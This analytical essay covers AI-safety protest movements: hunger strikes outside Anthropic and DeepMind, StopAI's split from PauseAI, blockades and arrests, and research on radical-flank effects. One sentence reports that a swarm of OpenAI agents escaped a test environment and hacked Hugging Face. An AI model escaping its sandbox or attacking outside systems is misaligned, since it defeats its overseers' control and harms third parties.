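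A hunger strike is a drastic act, but the striker's demand can be small. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside DeepMind's in London.

The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists three demands Reichstadter made of Anthropic: end development that endangers lives, use the company's resources to halt the global race, and have Amodei explain what gives him the right to risk other people's lives. Trazzi asked only for the conditional statement from Hassabis. The newspaper wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too, but Reichstadter's own post told Anthropic to stop immediately. Passers-by probably missed the difference between the two demands, since a reporter who had interviewed Reichstadter missed it.

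A hunger striker's goal can also differ from the condition for ending the strike. Reichstadter wanted an end to the AI race, but he said he would fast until Amodei agreed to meet him. His goal was far-reaching and his condition for stopping was modest, which fits the distinction between goals and readiness to compromise. Neither company responded publicly. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after he fainted, and Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days.

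Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as wanting the company to stop recursive self-improvement, spend all its money on lobbying for an AI treaty between two countries, and warn its users. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was still fasting on December 2, the tenth day.

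Callender also published eight conditions and said that any one of them would end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes four that involve action on AI:

- Anthropic labels every product with a warning headed "AI might kill everyone".
- Anthropic halts all AI research and training and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty.
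- Countries ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.

The other four include a serious decline in his health and a decision that he could spend his time better elsewhere.

Anthropic needs to meet only the easiest of Callender's four conditions, because any one is enough. Requiring all four would have been as demanding as the treaty. Anthropic had already told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, so a warning to customers would extend that admission, though a company might hate to print those words on its products. TechSpot put the warning label in its headline, but a less careful reporter could easily have led with the 80% of revenue.

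Callender's strike therefore combines a drastic tactic with a limited minimum demand, and Reichstadter's combined the same tactic with a broader one. Comparing the public's reactions to the two strikes would not isolate the effect of the demand, because AI risk became a much more familiar subject in the 14 months between them.

### How StopAI left PauseAI

StopAI's founders, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI and, by two accounts, split from it over tactics. In a profile of Reichstadter, the journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) writes that the two apparently bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI did not allow. According to Transformer, PauseAI says that its leaders would not let the two take illegal direct action, so the pair founded StopAI in 2024.

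By September 2025, however, StopAI's goals were also more radical than PauseAI's. If PauseAI gained or lost support because of StopAI, a researcher could not tell whether StopAI's blockades or its plan to destroy existing models had caused the change. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth differed less in their demands, so comparing them is a better way to study the effect of tactics.

StopAI's blockades have also disrupted other people less than their appearance suggests. In February 2025 its members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of them until police removed some of them. Kirchner said they were putting their bodies on the line to stop OpenAI from building AGI, but KQED reported that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. The activists themselves bore most of the consequences. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance,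 and reporters believed she was the first anti-AI protester to be jailed for direct action. In this respect the blockades resemble a hunger strike more than Just Stop Oil's action on the M25.

StopAI changed its language but still wanted a permanent ban. Its early banners and chants were about everyone dying. Matthew Hall, whom members elected leader in the autumn of 2025, thought that people shut down when they became too scared, and the group began to talk about harms other than extinction. The change apparently frustrated Kirchner, who saw it as a retreat from the group's radical message.

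### The threat to OpenAI

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from someone linked to StopAI. StopAI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced his actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. StopAI had promised in its proposal that it would never turn violent and would condemn anyone who did.

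PauseAI's American branch also condemned violence, emphasized its commitment to obeying the law, and said it had never worked with StopAI. But PauseAI had co-organized a small protest in 2024 with the man StopAI named. The branch's statement can still be true, since working with one person is different from working with his organization, but an opponent could use the protest to tie PauseAI to the threat.

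In its statement, PauseAI distanced itself from a rival organization, while StopAI distanced itself from one of its own members. StopAI is a radical flank compared with PauseAI, but it was the moderate party compared with that member, who had allegedly given up on nonviolence. StopAI also had the harder task, because outsiders had to rely on the group's own claim that the man did not represent it.

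Violence over AI has continued since then. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and an attacker fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home to protest plans for data centers. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, thinks more such attacks are quite likely. StopAI could look milder beside these attackers, or the public could come to associate all disruptive protest about AI with arson.

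### How the standard for a radical demand moved

The idea of stopping AI development predates 2026. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed a letter calling for a pause. But the companies kept building more powerful models, and the demand to slow down still came from campaigners outside them.

In September 2026 people who had been building the technology made similar demands. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Four days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry needed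 to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

These endorsements made slowing down more respectable but fell well short of what PauseAI wanted. Suppose that, on a scale of demands, the status quo is at 0, pacing at 20, a pause at 50 and a permanent ban at 100. If the endorsements move the public's reference point from 0 to 20, a pause seems 30 points away instead of 50, and a ban 80 instead of 100. Both then sound less extreme, even though radicals have asked for nothing new.

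The endorsements may also have created a competitor to PauseAI. Someone who supported PauseAI because it was the best-known group worried about the speed of AI could now decide that pacing was enough. In the example, a person whose view is at 25 is much closer to Amodei than to PauseAI. People who want training to stop have no reason to switch.

Whether PauseAI became more or less radical depends on the comparison. Its demand was closer to what powerful people were saying than it had been a year earlier. But an audience that regards Amodei as part of the same cause may see him as the moderate and PauseAI as the radical flank. Many campaigners would reject that description because they see Anthropic as their target.

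By November, campaigners were also emphasizing different demands. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared one day before Anthropic's shares began trading. On the day of the listing, Coxon called for Anthropic to lobby governments and coordinate with other companies for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in its prospectus that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design their next generations without supervision. Anthropic and the protesters therefore agreed about part of the danger but disagreed about whether supervision was enough.

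Activists may have helped bring about this change, but events are a strong rival explanation. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. After the incident, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, and they reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation. The same events probably made company heads more willing to talk about pacing. A researcher who noticed only that protests grew around the time pacing became respectable might wrongly credit the protests.

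Other audiences' views changed less. In the autumn, President Trump announced that he wanted AI companies to "self-police", even though they were among those asking for federal and international rules. The White House could therefore consider a demand for regulation radical even when AI companies considered it ordinary.

### What research on other movements predicts

A lawful group with a far-reaching demand, such as the Future of Life Institute, should have little effect on support for moderates if the American experiments on climate and animal rights are a good guide. The effect could be larger for AI, because a pause and a prohibition are positions on nearly the same scale, unlike the two groups' goals in the climate experiment.

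The prohibition will probably have less effect on bargaining, because a company has little to fear from a list of signatures. Former employees such as Coxon may be more persuasive because they have seen the work from the inside.

The evidence suggests that a disruptive group with a more limited demand, such as Pull the Plug, will attract more attention but lower approval of its activists, and that moderates will gain slightly or not at all. The group may avoid some of the backlash that road blockades provoke, because it mostly inconveniences industry guests. In September 2026 one of its members climbed on a chair at an AI conference in London and made a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. The likes indicate reach and some approval, but many may have come from people who already agreed.

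StopAI combines disruption with the most far-reaching demand, so the experiments predict that it will be the least popular of the four organizations. They also suggest that moderates could gain slightly from its tactics. The risk to moderates would be larger if StopAI's members turned to violence. Hunger strikers should provoke less anger than any group that blocks or interrupts people, but moderates also have less to gain from the contrast with them.

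Most of these predictions assume that people know about at least two groups. Most British people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but the London march in February 2026, the largest protest specifically about AI until then, had only about 300 people at its peak. If 2% of the public heard about both a StopAI blockade and a more moderate group, even a gain among them as large as the 3.8 points in the American climate experiment would add less than 0.1 points to the moderates' average support.

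Smaller audiences may know the groups much better. Anthropic's employees have to walk past a hunger striker at the entrance, and officials who work on AI policy probably know the difference between PauseAI and StopAI. An effect on a few hundred such people could matter more than an effect on public opinion, but the experiments recruited members of the public. David Krueger, an AI professor who runs the campaign group Evitable, doubted that the November protests would influence many of Anthropic's employees. He thought some of them had become too accepting of the company's approach.

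StopAI bases its own prediction on a finding from civil resistance research that peaceful campaigns usually succeed in overthrowing tyrannical governments when they engage 3.5% of the population, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. In its proposal, StopAI says it cites the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest, but then makes reaching it the group's whole plan. Campaigns to remove a government are a poor guide to campaigns for a technical regulation that other countries would also have to adopt.

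StopAI's other example is Just Stop Oil, which it says used roadblocks to pressure Parliament into ending new oil and gas licenses. The 2024 change of government at least partly explains that policy. Even if the roadblocks helped, the example would show only that a disruptive group can win its own demand. Just Stop Oil's demand was also far more limited than a ban on an entire technology.

### The dispute over an AI flank

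Campaigners and researchers disagree about whether moderates should welcome these groups. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says confrontation can raise the profile of an issue so that "all boats rise", or tarnish the whole movement, particularly if people turn to violence.

Her example of a benefit is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly increasing attention to insulation, and more moderate groups then gained traction and won policy changes. Rising energy prices could also have drawn attention to insulation. If the protests did help, they are a better precedent for Pull the Plug than for StopAI, because Insulate Britain combined disruption with a limited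 demand that moderates already shared.

Rogers also thinks a variety of tactics worked for the climate movement because its groups agreed on an overall goal. AI campaigners agree less on goals. Some fear human extinction, while others object to data centers, lost jobs or the use of artists' work. A moderate who wants independent safety tests may gain nothing when a radical flank draws attention to data centers' use of water.

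Trazzi defends more forceful action on the grounds that quiet protest is easy to ignore. Before his hunger strike, he went to a brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. He thinks campaigners put pressure on a company by coming back every day and "actually being annoying". This argument concerns direct pressure on the target, so it could be right even if the public dislikes the activists. But Trazzi's strike lasted about a week, and DeepMind did not respond.

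Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's international organization, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He predicts that the public would react against it and that the laboratories would use it to portray their opponents as criminals. Yet eight months before his comments appeared, PauseAI's British branch organized the London march with Pull the Plug, and Fournes told the crowd that their differences made their shared conclusion more persuasive. He was willing to march beside people with different goals, but he objects to their tactics.

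In a September 2025 essay, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued against building a popular AI safety movement at all, partly because it would expose reasonable organizations "to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expected a broad movement to muddy policy debates with impractical or misguided proposals. A movement could do this without ever breaking the law, so banning illegal action, as PauseAI does, would not address this objection.

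Leicht argues that moderates and radicals in AI safety share too many funders and staff for outsiders to see them as separate. A policy institute cannot easily present itself as the reasonable alternative to protesters if the same donor funds both. In the experiments where moderates benefited from a radical flank, the moderate group had its own name and no connection to the radicals, so if Leicht is right, those results may not apply to AI safety.

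There is some evidence of such connections. Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller, who lead PauseAI in the United States and Britain, both come from the established AI safety and effective altruism communities. Pull the Plug's backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman signed, hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement. It soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks. Even after he left, opponents could still quote the remark against the center.

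Other evidence suggests that the groups are further apart than Leicht fears. In February 2025 a StopAI protester interrupted an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that helps govern Anthropic. ControlAI publicly criticizes the main funder of AI safety work. Such attacks can separate moderates from a radical flank even if the moderates say nothing, but only if outsiders hear about them, and most people probably never do.

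The disagreement is partly about who the moderates are. Fournes worries that activists who break the law could hurt PauseAI. In Leicht's argument, the protesters who hurt policy organizations could include PauseAI itself. Evidence that StopAI helped PauseAI would therefore answer Fournes's worry but not Leicht's, because a more popular PauseAI might still embarrass a think tank that shares its funders.

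The protests on November 19, 2026, the day of Anthropic's listing, show how much the separation between groups can depend on reporting. Former laboratory researchers spoke at a lawful rally outside the company's headquarters. At noon StopAI members sat down in front of the doors, and police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* described two rallies and called StopAI a second group, which gave viewers the information to contrast the researchers with StopAI. IBTimes UK wrote that the demonstrations "escalated" later in the day when StopAI blocked the entrance. The headline of KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) mentioned one protest and put the arrests first. Someone who saw only that headline could have assumed that the police had arrested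 the researchers.
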